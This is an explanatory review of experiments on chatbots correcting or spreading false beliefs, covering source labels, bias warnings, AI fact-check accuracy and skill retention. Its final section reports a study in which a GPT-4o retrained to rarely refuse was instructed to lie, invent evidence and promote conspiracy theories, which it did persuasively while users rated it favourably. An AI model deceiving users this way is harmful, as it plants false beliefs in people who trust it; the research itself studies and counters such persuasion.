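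A partial change can still matter. In the antisemitism experiment, the chatbot's task was only to argue against a conspiracy theory, but among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, the dialogue also raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Participants who already viewed Jews favourably changed little, and there was no significant effect across the whole sample.

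## The same chatbot presented as a machine or a person

DebunkBot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12 to 17 points more than an unrelated chat did. Short corrections from other Facebook users lowered belief in false claims about COVID-19 by about five points at best. People may take correction better from a machine than from a person, but other differences could also explain the gap. The Facebook users wrote brief comments under a public post, while DebunkBot wrote at length, in private, and answered the particular reasons each person had given. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that the original DebunkBot experiment had no human baseline, so that experiment can't separate these explanations either.

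Researchers can test whether it matters who people think is speaking by using the same chatbot for everyone and changing only the source label, which is what they tell participants about who wrote or spoke a message. They tell one group that it is talking to an AI and another that it is talking to a person. The evidence, length and tailoring of the messages stay roughly the same, so a difference in belief between the groups should come from the label.

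Asking people after a debate whether they thought their opponent was an AI can't establish that this belief affected how persuaded they were. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37 per cent higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view than people who thought it was human. But the debate may have influenced their guess, since someone who has just lost an argument might prefer to think that a computer won it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random whether to tell people that the opponent is an AI or a human, provided that people believe what they are told.

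There were good reasons to expect the AI label to work better than the human one. It might make the chatbot seem more neutral, and make people less worried about losing face and less likely to resist because they feel pressured.

### Calling the chatbot an expert

Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. All then had a two-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to lower their confidence in that belief. Some read that they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the chatbot wrote in its usual style or imitated a person.

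Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. The study had no control group, but any ordinary drift in belief should be the same under both labels.

However, an expert isn't necessarily a person. When people in the expert group described the conversation afterwards, only 45 per cent clearly referred to a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Disbelief can make a real effect too small to detect. Suppose a human label adds six points for people who believe it and nothing for anyone else. If everyone who didn't suspect an AI believed the label (79 per cent), the two groups would differ by 4.7 points. If only those who clearly referred to a human believed it, they would differ by 2.7. The margin of error on a similar comparison in this experiment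 was about 2.4 points, so the experiment would probably have detected the larger difference but could easily have missed the smaller one.

The result did not change when the researchers left out people who suspected they were talking to an AI. More people dropped out under the expert label (47.5 per cent, against 42.7 per cent), but the labels still did not differ when the researchers counted everyone who left as unmoved. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, which means the data were about 518,000 times more likely under the model with no effect than under the alternative. The alternative included the label, the writing style and every combination of them with the type of belief, so the figure is evidence against all of these effects together and much weaker evidence against a small effect of the label alone.

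In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues had 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief talk with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. They told each participant that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. People became less certain under all three labels, and 29 per cent switched to the accurate belief. For example, one participant who had thought there was widespread fraud in the 2020 election ended by choosing the statement that there was none.

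The expert label reduced certainty more than the survey-participant label did, but the ChatGPT label was not significantly more effective than the survey-participant label. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) takes this to mean that people still prefer human experts. That may be right, but the inference rests on comparing each label with the survey participant, not the expert with ChatGPT. If the expert label truly reduced certainty by 12 points, ChatGPT by 10 and the survey participant by 8, an experiment that could detect only differences of four points or more would produce the same pattern, although the expert would be just two points ahead of ChatGPT. The result on the machine heuristic is clearer, since people who thought of AI as objective and knowledgeable were not noticeably more persuaded by the ChatGPT label than people who did not.

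### Arguing about COVID-19

Many of the DebunkBot participants chose a theory that had little effect on their own lives. About 15 per cent discussed the Kennedy assassination, and only 8 per cent discussed a theory about health. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the speaker to matter more when the subject affected people personally. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory about the pandemic.

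A control group chatted with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about the fire service. The other participants debated their theory with the same model for three rounds. Participants given the AI label knew it was an AI, while those given the human label thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human label believable, the researchers used an elaborate background story, artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. In both debate groups, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies to sound more human.

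The table shows the results for the 554 people in the final sample.

| Group | Average change in belief points | Share who ended below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about the fire service | +0.8 | under 1% |
| Debate, AI label | −7.1 | 12% |
| Debate, human label | −12.9 | 18% |

Belief fell by 5.88 points more under the human label than under the AI label (95 per cent confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. It made no difference which of the three humans people thought they were talking to. More people also abandoned their theory under the human label (18 per cent, compared with 12 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance.

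The size of the advantage depends on the researchers' decision to exclude and replace 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. About 180 people remained under the human label, so the exclusions removed roughly a third of those who had completed that version. The researchers did not deceive the group under the AI label, so its sceptics stayed in the sample. The people who remained under the human label may simply have been more trusting than those under the AI label.

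By a rough calculation, including the excluded people would reduce the advantage from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had lowered their belief by about 7 points, like those under the AI label. It would fall to about 1.7 if they had not changed their minds at all. Ballot and colleagues found no difference between the excluded and retained people in age, education or initial belief, and the effect remained after they adjusted for a difference in gender. But they did not measure how trusting people were.

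### Neutrality, face and pressure

Ballot and colleagues also asked participants to rate several statements about how the debate had felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers contradicted all three reasons for expecting the AI label to do better.

Participants rated the human-labelled partner as more neutral, by about 0.7 of a point (d = 0.52). They also felt less pressured by it, as measured by statements such as "tried to force their opinion on me" (d = 0.26). Counterarguing, a common sign of reactance, did not clearly differ between the labels. Threat to face was also lower under the human label (d = 0.24), though the statements used to measure it were about whether the replies had undermined people's self-worth or made them feel less unique, which is only part of losing face.

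The researchers then estimated how much of the human label's advantage each of these feelings explained. Perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 belief points, or two-thirds of the advantage. They found no clear evidence that face threat or threat to freedom contributed. However, people rated neutrality after the debate, so the result doesn't establish that they changed their minds because the human seemed fairer. Someone who has just been persuaded by another person will tend to find that person reasonable.

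The same problem affects the evidence on the machine heuristic. Among people who saw the AI label, those who held the heuristic more strongly changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). They may have accepted the argument because they trusted machines, or they may have agreed that "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs" because an AI had just persuaded them. Either way, trust in machines was not strong enough across the group to make the AI seem more neutral than a person.

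The chatbot's manner may also have made it less effective when it was labeled an AI. Rewriting the replies to sound human made them less polite and less eager to avoid conflict, which people might accept from a journalist but find strange from an AI. Ballot and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result, because a human-like style made no difference under either label in the 2025 experiment. But David Rand, who worked on that experiment and on DebunkBot, described an unpublished result to The Wall Street Journal. A condescending chatbot was somewhat less effective than a neutral one when people knew it was an AI, but no less effective when they thought it was an expert. An affirming manner made no difference compared with a neutral one. People may therefore judge rudeness more harshly in a machine than in an expert, although condescension did make them less interested in talking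 to the supposed expert.

### Messages people only read

A label might matter more when people read a message and can't question its author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the messages to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author.

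Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose by about one point less under the AI label than under the human one, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. The null result is fairly convincing because 92 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. When the researchers excluded those who did not, the human advantage grew to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

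These messages argued for policies that few people had firm views on and did not correct anything. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, tested a true correction with 543 people in China. Participants read a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, then a correction attributed to the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission, or an unspecified online source. They then rated their agreement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement was 0.41 points higher when the correction was attributed to the commission than when it was attributed to DeepSeek, or about seven points on a 0 to 100 scale.

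But DeepSeek did no worse than the unspecified source, so it seems more likely that naming an official body helped than that naming a machine hurt. The researchers did not measure what people believed beforehand, so the experiment can't show how far the corrections changed their minds. Corrections that acknowledged common worries about the vaccine before answering them did 0.31 of a point better than one-sided corrections, whoever supposedly wrote them.

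In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) showed American parents a Reddit-style thread claiming that the HPV vaccine causes autoimmune disease. A reply corrected the claim in identical words, under the name of either a bot called "AI_checker" or an ordinary human user. On a five-point scale measuring the accuracy of their beliefs, parents averaged 3.53 after the bot's correction, 3.34 after the user's and 3.26 if they had seen no thread. Only the bot's score was significantly higher than the score for no thread, but the bot's and the user's scores did not differ significantly. The label was also easy to overlook, since only 46 to 60 per cent of parents correctly recalled who had made the correction. Once another user raised a second false claim, neither the bot nor the human corrector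 improved parents' beliefs.

A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

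### Willing to listen to the other side

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) provides the best evidence for an advantage of the AI label. Across four experiments, about 2,100 participants read an argument against their own position on a divisive subject. The researchers wrote the messages but told some participants that an AI had produced them and others that a human had.

In the first two experiments, people thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than another participant or an expert on health care. In the third, people were more open to an argument about vaccination, and more willing to share it and look for similar information, when it came from Google's chatbot Bard than when it came from a social media influencer. In the fourth, an argument about gun control made people feel warmer towards the other side when it came from an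 AI than when it came from an advocacy group (40.5 versus 36.0 on a scale of warmth).

These results conflict less with the debunking experiments than they seem to, because people can be willing to listen without changing their minds. A supporter of gun control may consider an AI's case against it fairly and still find it weak. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary. The messages also weren't necessarily accurate. According to Walsh's (2025) *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people who supported vaccines read the case against them. Openness to such arguments could help a chatbot mislead people as easily as correct them.

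The difference in outcomes doesn't explain everything, because Lu and colleagues found that people thought an AI was less biased than an expert, while Ballot and colleagues found that people thought an AI was less neutral than a student or a journalist. The choice of humans may explain part of this. An influencer or an advocacy group obviously wants to persuade people, so a machine can compare well without seeming very neutral. The health care expert is harder to explain this way, but participants rated that expert after reading a single message, whereas Ballot's participants had just had their beliefs challenged over three rounds.

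The topic may also matter. Xu's experiment and Ji and Zhang's, like Ballot's, were about health, where people might want someone to be accountable for advice. But Tang's experiment was also about health and showed no difference between the bot and the user, so the topic can't be the whole explanation.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed. Google renamed Bard in early 2024, and Gallegos and colleagues collected their data that year, while Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025. Ballot and colleagues suggest that by then people had had more disappointing experiences with chatbots and read more about how they mislead or manipulate. This is plausible, but their experiment differed from the earlier debunking experiment in both date and subject, so it can't show which was responsible. Repeating it with both health and non-health theories, under the same labels, would help separate the effects of date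 and subject.

The findings on belief change may also conflict less than they appear to. A human advantage of just under three points would fall within the margins of error of both Gallegos's and Ballot's experiments, although one measured support for policies and the other belief in conspiracy theories. An advantage that small could also have gone undetected in the 2025 debunking experiment if many people doubted the expert label. A human label therefore most likely adds between zero and a few points of belief change, perhaps more for health. None of the experiments on belief found a significant advantage for the AI label over a human one.

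So the chatbots' success does not seem to come from people knowing they are talking to a machine. This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that the effect shrank when they kept the chatbot from using facts. But a warning that a particular chatbot is biased could still matter.

People may find it easier to admit a mistake to a chatbot than to someone they know, but the label experiments have mostly not tested this. All the supposed humans were strangers, and in the debunking experiments they spoke to people in private. So far no label experiment has compared a chatbot with a relative in the family group chat.

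### Chatbots against real people

Presenting a chatbot as a person shows how people respond to the idea of a human speaker, but a real person would also forget facts, type slowly, get annoyed or tell a moving story. To find out whether chatbots debunk better than people, researchers would have to let human debunkers argue with believers, with the same time and evidence as the chatbots. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest comparisons involve opinions and quiz answers.

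Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, paired 200 Israelis with another person or a GPT-4 chatbot to consider five policy questions, such as a tax on fatty food. Some chatted with their partner over Telegram, while others only read paragraphs their partner had written. Everyone knew whether the partner was human. Participants who chatted changed 23.6 per cent of their answers with a human partner and 19.2 per cent with the bot. Among those who only read, the figures were 21.2 and 18.4 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each group had only 50 people. The human partners also were not told to persuade anyone, and sometimes agreed with the participant from the start.

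People relied more on AI advisers than on human ones for questions with a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the experiment that compared advisers, participants relied on AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and on human advisers 65 per cent of the time.

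This gap reflects both who gave the advice and what the advice said. The human advisers were other participants, and an AI can probably produce a fluent explanation of a physics problem faster than most of them. Trust in the adviser may have contributed too, because a record of good advice helped the AI more than it helped the humans. But people had no particular stake in the questions, so nobody had to give up a belief they had defended for years. The AI's advantage was also not a sign of accuracy, since in another of the experiments, where people never learned the right answers, an AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time.

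The human advisers were not professional persuaders, but chatbots have also done well against more motivated or skilled people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared them with people who had an incentive to persuade. Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and debaters. If chatbots only match such experts on politics, their advantage in debunking may come mostly from recalling obscure facts on demand.

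Boissin and colleagues expect that a human expert would do just as well if they could produce the same facts as calmly, but they doubt that many people could. Testing this would take two groups of human debunkers. One group would argue from their own knowledge, to show how well people do in practice. The other would restate the chatbot's evidence in their own words, to show whether a person delivers it better or worse than a machine.

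Rand's advice to anyone arguing with a conspiracy theorist resembles the second group. He told The Wall Street Journal that they could practise with DebunkBot beforehand or, better still, hand the other person a phone and have them talk to it on the spot. This would combine the friend's relationship with the chatbot's facts, but researchers have yet to test whether someone who feels ambushed by a friend with a phone would be as open-minded as a paid volunteer.

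## When chatbot corrections lose their effect

The label experiments told people only whether they were talking to a machine or a person. Politicians who attack chatbots usually make a more specific accusation, that chatbots favour the other side. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have warned that it repeats human prejudices. If people believe such accusations, chatbots may become less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs.

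A chatbot's correction can fail because people distrust the chatbot, because the chatbot is wrong, or because people rely on it so much that they get worse at judging claims on their own. These failures need different remedies. A more accurate chatbot won't help someone who thinks it works for the other party, and greater trust in chatbots would make their mistakes more harmful.

### A warning about political bias

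*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of distrust on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, then discussed it for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

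Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read no warning, and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third read a light partisan warning that the chatbot's training data leaned towards the opposing party's views (left for Republicans, right for Democrats).

The heavy warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. Republicans also read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All the facts and photographs were genuine, so a critic could make the same company look biased in either direction without lying.

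| Warning before the conversation | Average change in agreement (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of belief change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| General warning about bias | about −1.17 | about 2% |
| Light partisan warning | −0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy partisan warning | −0.86 | 28% |

On a 0 to 100 scale, agreement would have fallen by 30 points without a warning and by 21.5 points after the heavy warning. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34.4 per cent of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who saw the heavy warning. The confidence intervals for the two partisan warnings overlap widely (16 to 40 per cent for the heavy one and 9 to 35 per cent for the light one), so the details about Altman may have added little.

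The true loss may be somewhat larger than 28 per cent. The experiment had no comparison group of people who held a misconception but discussed something else, so part of the 1.20-point fall may be ordinary drift. If drift accounted for 0.20 points, the heavy warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34 per cent.

The general warning had almost no effect (0.017 standard deviations in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning that AI can be biased and invent facts lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article they then read. These results make sense if people care about the direction of a bias. People who hear that a chatbot sometimes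 errs don't know which of its statements to doubt. If they hear that it favours the other party, they expect it to argue against their views whether or not those views are right.

Everyone talked to the same model with the same instructions, but people who had read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or stopped paying attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits best with motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that protect their party loyalties. But a careful person would also question an adviser more closely after hearing that the adviser was biased. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having the chatbot argue for both true and false claims, and seeing whether warned people became better at rejecting the false ones or just resisted everything.

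After the conversation, people who had read the heavy warning rated the chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). Their general trust in AI to provide reliable information fell less (d = −0.10). They seem to have discounted what this chatbot said about politics without losing much faith in AI as a whole. The drop in willingness could matter more outside an experiment, where people can avoid chatbots they think are biased.

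Roughly three-quarters of the belief change survived even the heavy warning, which is compatible with the earlier finding that facts account for most of a debunking dialogue's effect. Evidence makes a speaker's credibility less important, but people still depend on the speaker for facts they can't check during a short conversation. If a chatbot cites three studies showing that rent control reduces the supply of housing, the reader has to trust that it described them fairly and didn't leave out others. The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so their result is stronger evidence that perceived bias weakens a correction than the neutrality ratings that Ballot and colleagues collected after their debates.

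### A slanted chatbot without the warning

Chatbots with a real political slant can still be effective if nobody draws attention to the slant. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. The researchers never called the chatbots liberal or conservative, but they listed some of the outlets each one used, and most participants recognised the slant.

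In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots to check political headlines. Trust generally rose for true headlines and fell for false ones, whichever chatbot people used. A political mismatch mattered mainly when a true headline favoured the other party. Trust in such a headline rose less if the chatbot also seemed to lean towards that party than if it seemed more moderate. This fits the argument from interest, because a conservative learns little when a left-leaning chatbot confirms good news for Democrats. But by the same argument, conservatives should also discount a left-leaning chatbot that rejects a false headline favouring Republicans, and the researchers found no such pattern.

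This seems to conflict with the effect of the bias warnings, but the two experiments differed. Participants had little stake in most of the headlines, while the economic misconceptions were their own views. Nobody warned participants against the slanted chatbots, which also displayed their sources.

A chatbot's reputation may have the same effect as a warning. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans on fact checks by Perplexity and by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity as the source did not divide them in this way.

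### Fact checks that misled readers

Distrusting a chatbot is useful when it is wrong. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. The table shows its answers.

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
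| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The model correctly labelled 90 per cent of the false headlines but only 15 per cent of the true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that the model's overall accuracy was 52 per cent if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer.

About half of the experiment's 2,159 American participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the others said whether they would share them. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). Fact checks written by humans raised it by 18.1 points.

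The human fact checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and left belief in false headlines almost unchanged. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, which may explain why it could catch so many false ones without helping.

The model's mistakes also did harm. Belief in the four true headlines it labeled false was 12.8 points lower than in the control group. Belief in the two false headlines for which it gave uncertain answers was 9.1 points higher, though with only two headlines, this may reflect something peculiar about them. Such answers often contained phrases like "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support.

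The experiment mostly compares accurate, clear human fact checks with inaccurate or vague ones from ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that people prefer a human source. The human fact checks were always correct, opened with a clear verdict and mentioned the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected responses to them a year later, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see human or ChatGPT fact checks.

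### What better models have changed

DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment was "now outdated". The chatbots tested by He and colleagues could search the web, and correctly labelled 85 to 91 per cent of false headlines and 80 to 91 per cent of true ones. In their second experiment, 293 people chose which of the two chatbots to use. In both experiments, people rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after using a chatbot. The table gives the average change.

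| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, judged true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, judged false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, judged false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, judged true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots usually helped because they were usually right. When they wrongly rejected a true headline, trust fell about as much as it rose when they correctly confirmed one. These are before-and-after changes without a control group, and the headlines a chatbot gets wrong may be unusual. Still, the pattern matches the harm from ChatGPT's errors in 2023.

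The first experiment's figures can also show why ChatGPT 3.5 failed. If its readers had responded to clear verdicts as readers did in that experiment and ignored the uncertain ones, its three correct verdicts on true headlines would have added 2.79 points of trust, and its four wrong ones would have removed 3.84. That is a net loss of about 0.05 points per headline across the 20 true headlines. Under the same assumptions, a model that judged 17 of the 20 correctly and three wrongly would raise trust by about 0.65 points per headline. The model's accuracy alone could therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies, although He and colleagues also point to their use of recent headlines and live conversations.

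Uncertainty also had a different effect when it came from the newer chatbots. When they labelled a false headline "Unverifiable", trust in it fell by 0.49 points in one experiment and 0.66 in the other. People may take a blunt label as a warning, whereas they took ChatGPT's "It is possible" as encouragement. But the same label lowered trust in true headlines in the first experiment and slightly raised it in the second, so people don't interpret it consistently.

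Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from web search. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Each model was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the ratings. Where reasoning at length before answering improved a model's score, it added only about 0.06 on average, and it slightly lowered the score of one Google model. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50.

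When GPT-4o had no search, giving it summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised its score to 0.90, but each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model could often look up the answer. Such summaries help with an old rumour but not with a new one that nobody has investigated. Companies have since released stronger models, but even these need some evidence to work with. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* cites a report that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash while the news was still breaking.

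On X, where people asked Grok and Perplexity for about 1.7 million fact checks between February and September 2025, accuracy was lower than in He's experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that in a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. Human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 per cent of the time, so some of these disagreements must come from claims that are hard to rate. In the study's survey experiment, AI fact checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier research. The 2023 study's finding that AI fact checks don't help readers is therefore out of date, but its evidence that people follow mistaken ones still applies.

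### Judging the news without help

Even an accurate, trusted chatbot could leave people less able to spot false claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. At the start, after two weeks and after four, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Then they judged new items without help.

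Participants' accuracy was 21 percentage points higher after the discussions than before them. This figure makes the chatbot look slightly better than it was, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it misjudged beforehand. Participants gave their later ratings just after the chatbot had explained the items to them, and its explanations were nearly always right.

Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Rani and colleagues warn that people may have come to rely on the chatbot and stopped looking closely for themselves.

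If people's skills had declined, however, they should also have done worse at the start of later sessions, before the chatbot had helped them. Accuracy then was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy had been slightly higher in week two. So there is no clear evidence of a loss that lasted from one session to the next. The sharper decline appeared only right after people had used the chatbot.

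Tiredness is one possible reason for the decline, since each session took about 40 minutes and the unaided test came last. But the first session had the same order, so tiredness explains the decline only if people became more bored or careless as the study went on. Careless people might well miss fakes in particular, because a convincing picture looks real at a glance. The later items could also have been harder, since the whole study used only 49 items.

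A control group that judged the same items for four weeks without a chatbot would help separate these explanations, but the study had none. The study was also small. Each person judged four new items per session, so a 15-point drop means the average participant got about 0.6 fewer items right. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, so the remaining 67 may not be typical even of paid volunteers.

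The transcripts and participants' written comments provide mixed evidence of dependence. The share of participants' messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent, and one participant admitted to being "fairly passive" by week four because the chatbot had done the checking. But participants also questioned the chatbot slightly more often in week four than at the start, which is hard to reconcile with growing passivity.

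The study provides stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that they became dependent on AI. After three sessions of good explanations, they were no better at judging new items. DebunkBot's lasting effect was mainly on the theories people had discussed with it. Someone who remembers the evidence that the Moon landings were real can still be fooled by a fabricated picture of a protest.

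The chatbot's teaching style might affect how well people later judge news on their own. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions did better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start had lower unaided accuracy before the conversations (−0.31). But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, and some would show a correlation by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already thinking carefully. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers would show whether questions teach people to judge news for themselves.

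## A chatbot that plants a false belief and then removes it

In 2023, ChatGPT misled readers when it mistakenly labelled true headlines as false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots mislead people deliberately, then tried to correct the false beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

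### For and against the same theory

Participants in the DebunkBot study already believed the theory they discussed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instead asked people for a theory they were unsure about, and analysed only those who rated it between 25 and 75 on the 0 to 100 scale. Participants could send the chatbot up to ten messages.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The experiment had no control group, but ordinary drift would have moved both groups in the same direction, so drift can't explain the gap of nearly 26 points between them.

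The second experiment used GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the two effects were again similar in size. The safeguards did not stop the model from promoting a theory when instructed to.

This complicates the earlier finding that debunking dialogues depend on facts, because a chatbot can also use facts, real or invented, to promote a false theory. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found no evidence that making more inaccurate claims made chatbots more persuasive, after controlling for the total number of claims. The amount of information seems to matter a great deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the AI was limited to messages of human length at human typing speed,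 it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A chatbot that gains an advantage by producing information quickly can use it on either side of an argument.

Truth did have some advantages. Very large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory than when it argued for one. The debunking conversations also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the misleading conversations had little effect. People may be willing to report more belief in a theory on a slider before they are willing to endorse it in a post.

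### A well-liked liar

Participants thought the misleading chatbot made stronger arguments, gave them more new information, and was more collaborative and less adversarial than the debunking one. Trust in AI also rose more among the people it had misled. The paragraph of the paper that pools these ratings across experiments appears to contradict this, but that paragraph is probably mistaken, because the abstract, the discussion and the separate results for the second and third experiments all show that people preferred the misleading chatbot.

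The preference is understandable, since people generally enjoy agreement more than correction. Before the conversation, participants had described what made them half-believe the theory. One chatbot built on those suspicions, and the other explained why they were unfounded.

Users may not notice when a chatbot misleads them. In the second experiment, people thought the two chatbots were about equally biased, although one had been told to promote a conspiracy theory. Lower initial trust in AI did not consistently protect people either.

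### How the correction worked

After rating the chatbot, the people it had misled read a message explaining that it might have given them false information and that the study was about AI persuasion. They had to answer questions to confirm they understood. Then they began a second chat with a new instance of the model, which had different instructions. In the first experiment, both chats used the same retrained GPT-4o.

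The new instance received the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. Its own instructions were to acknowledge the person's experience without judgement, identify each false claim and correct it in detail. It had to address all of the claims in its first message so that even someone who left early would see a full rebuttal.

Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. On average, someone who began at 50 would have risen to about 64 and then fallen to about 44. The second experiment produced the same pattern. The readers of the warehouse fire story had also held their false belief for only a few minutes, yet a one-line retraction hardly changed how they reasoned. A detailed rebuttal of particular claims did far more here, although these participants rated their belief directly and did not have to reason from it.

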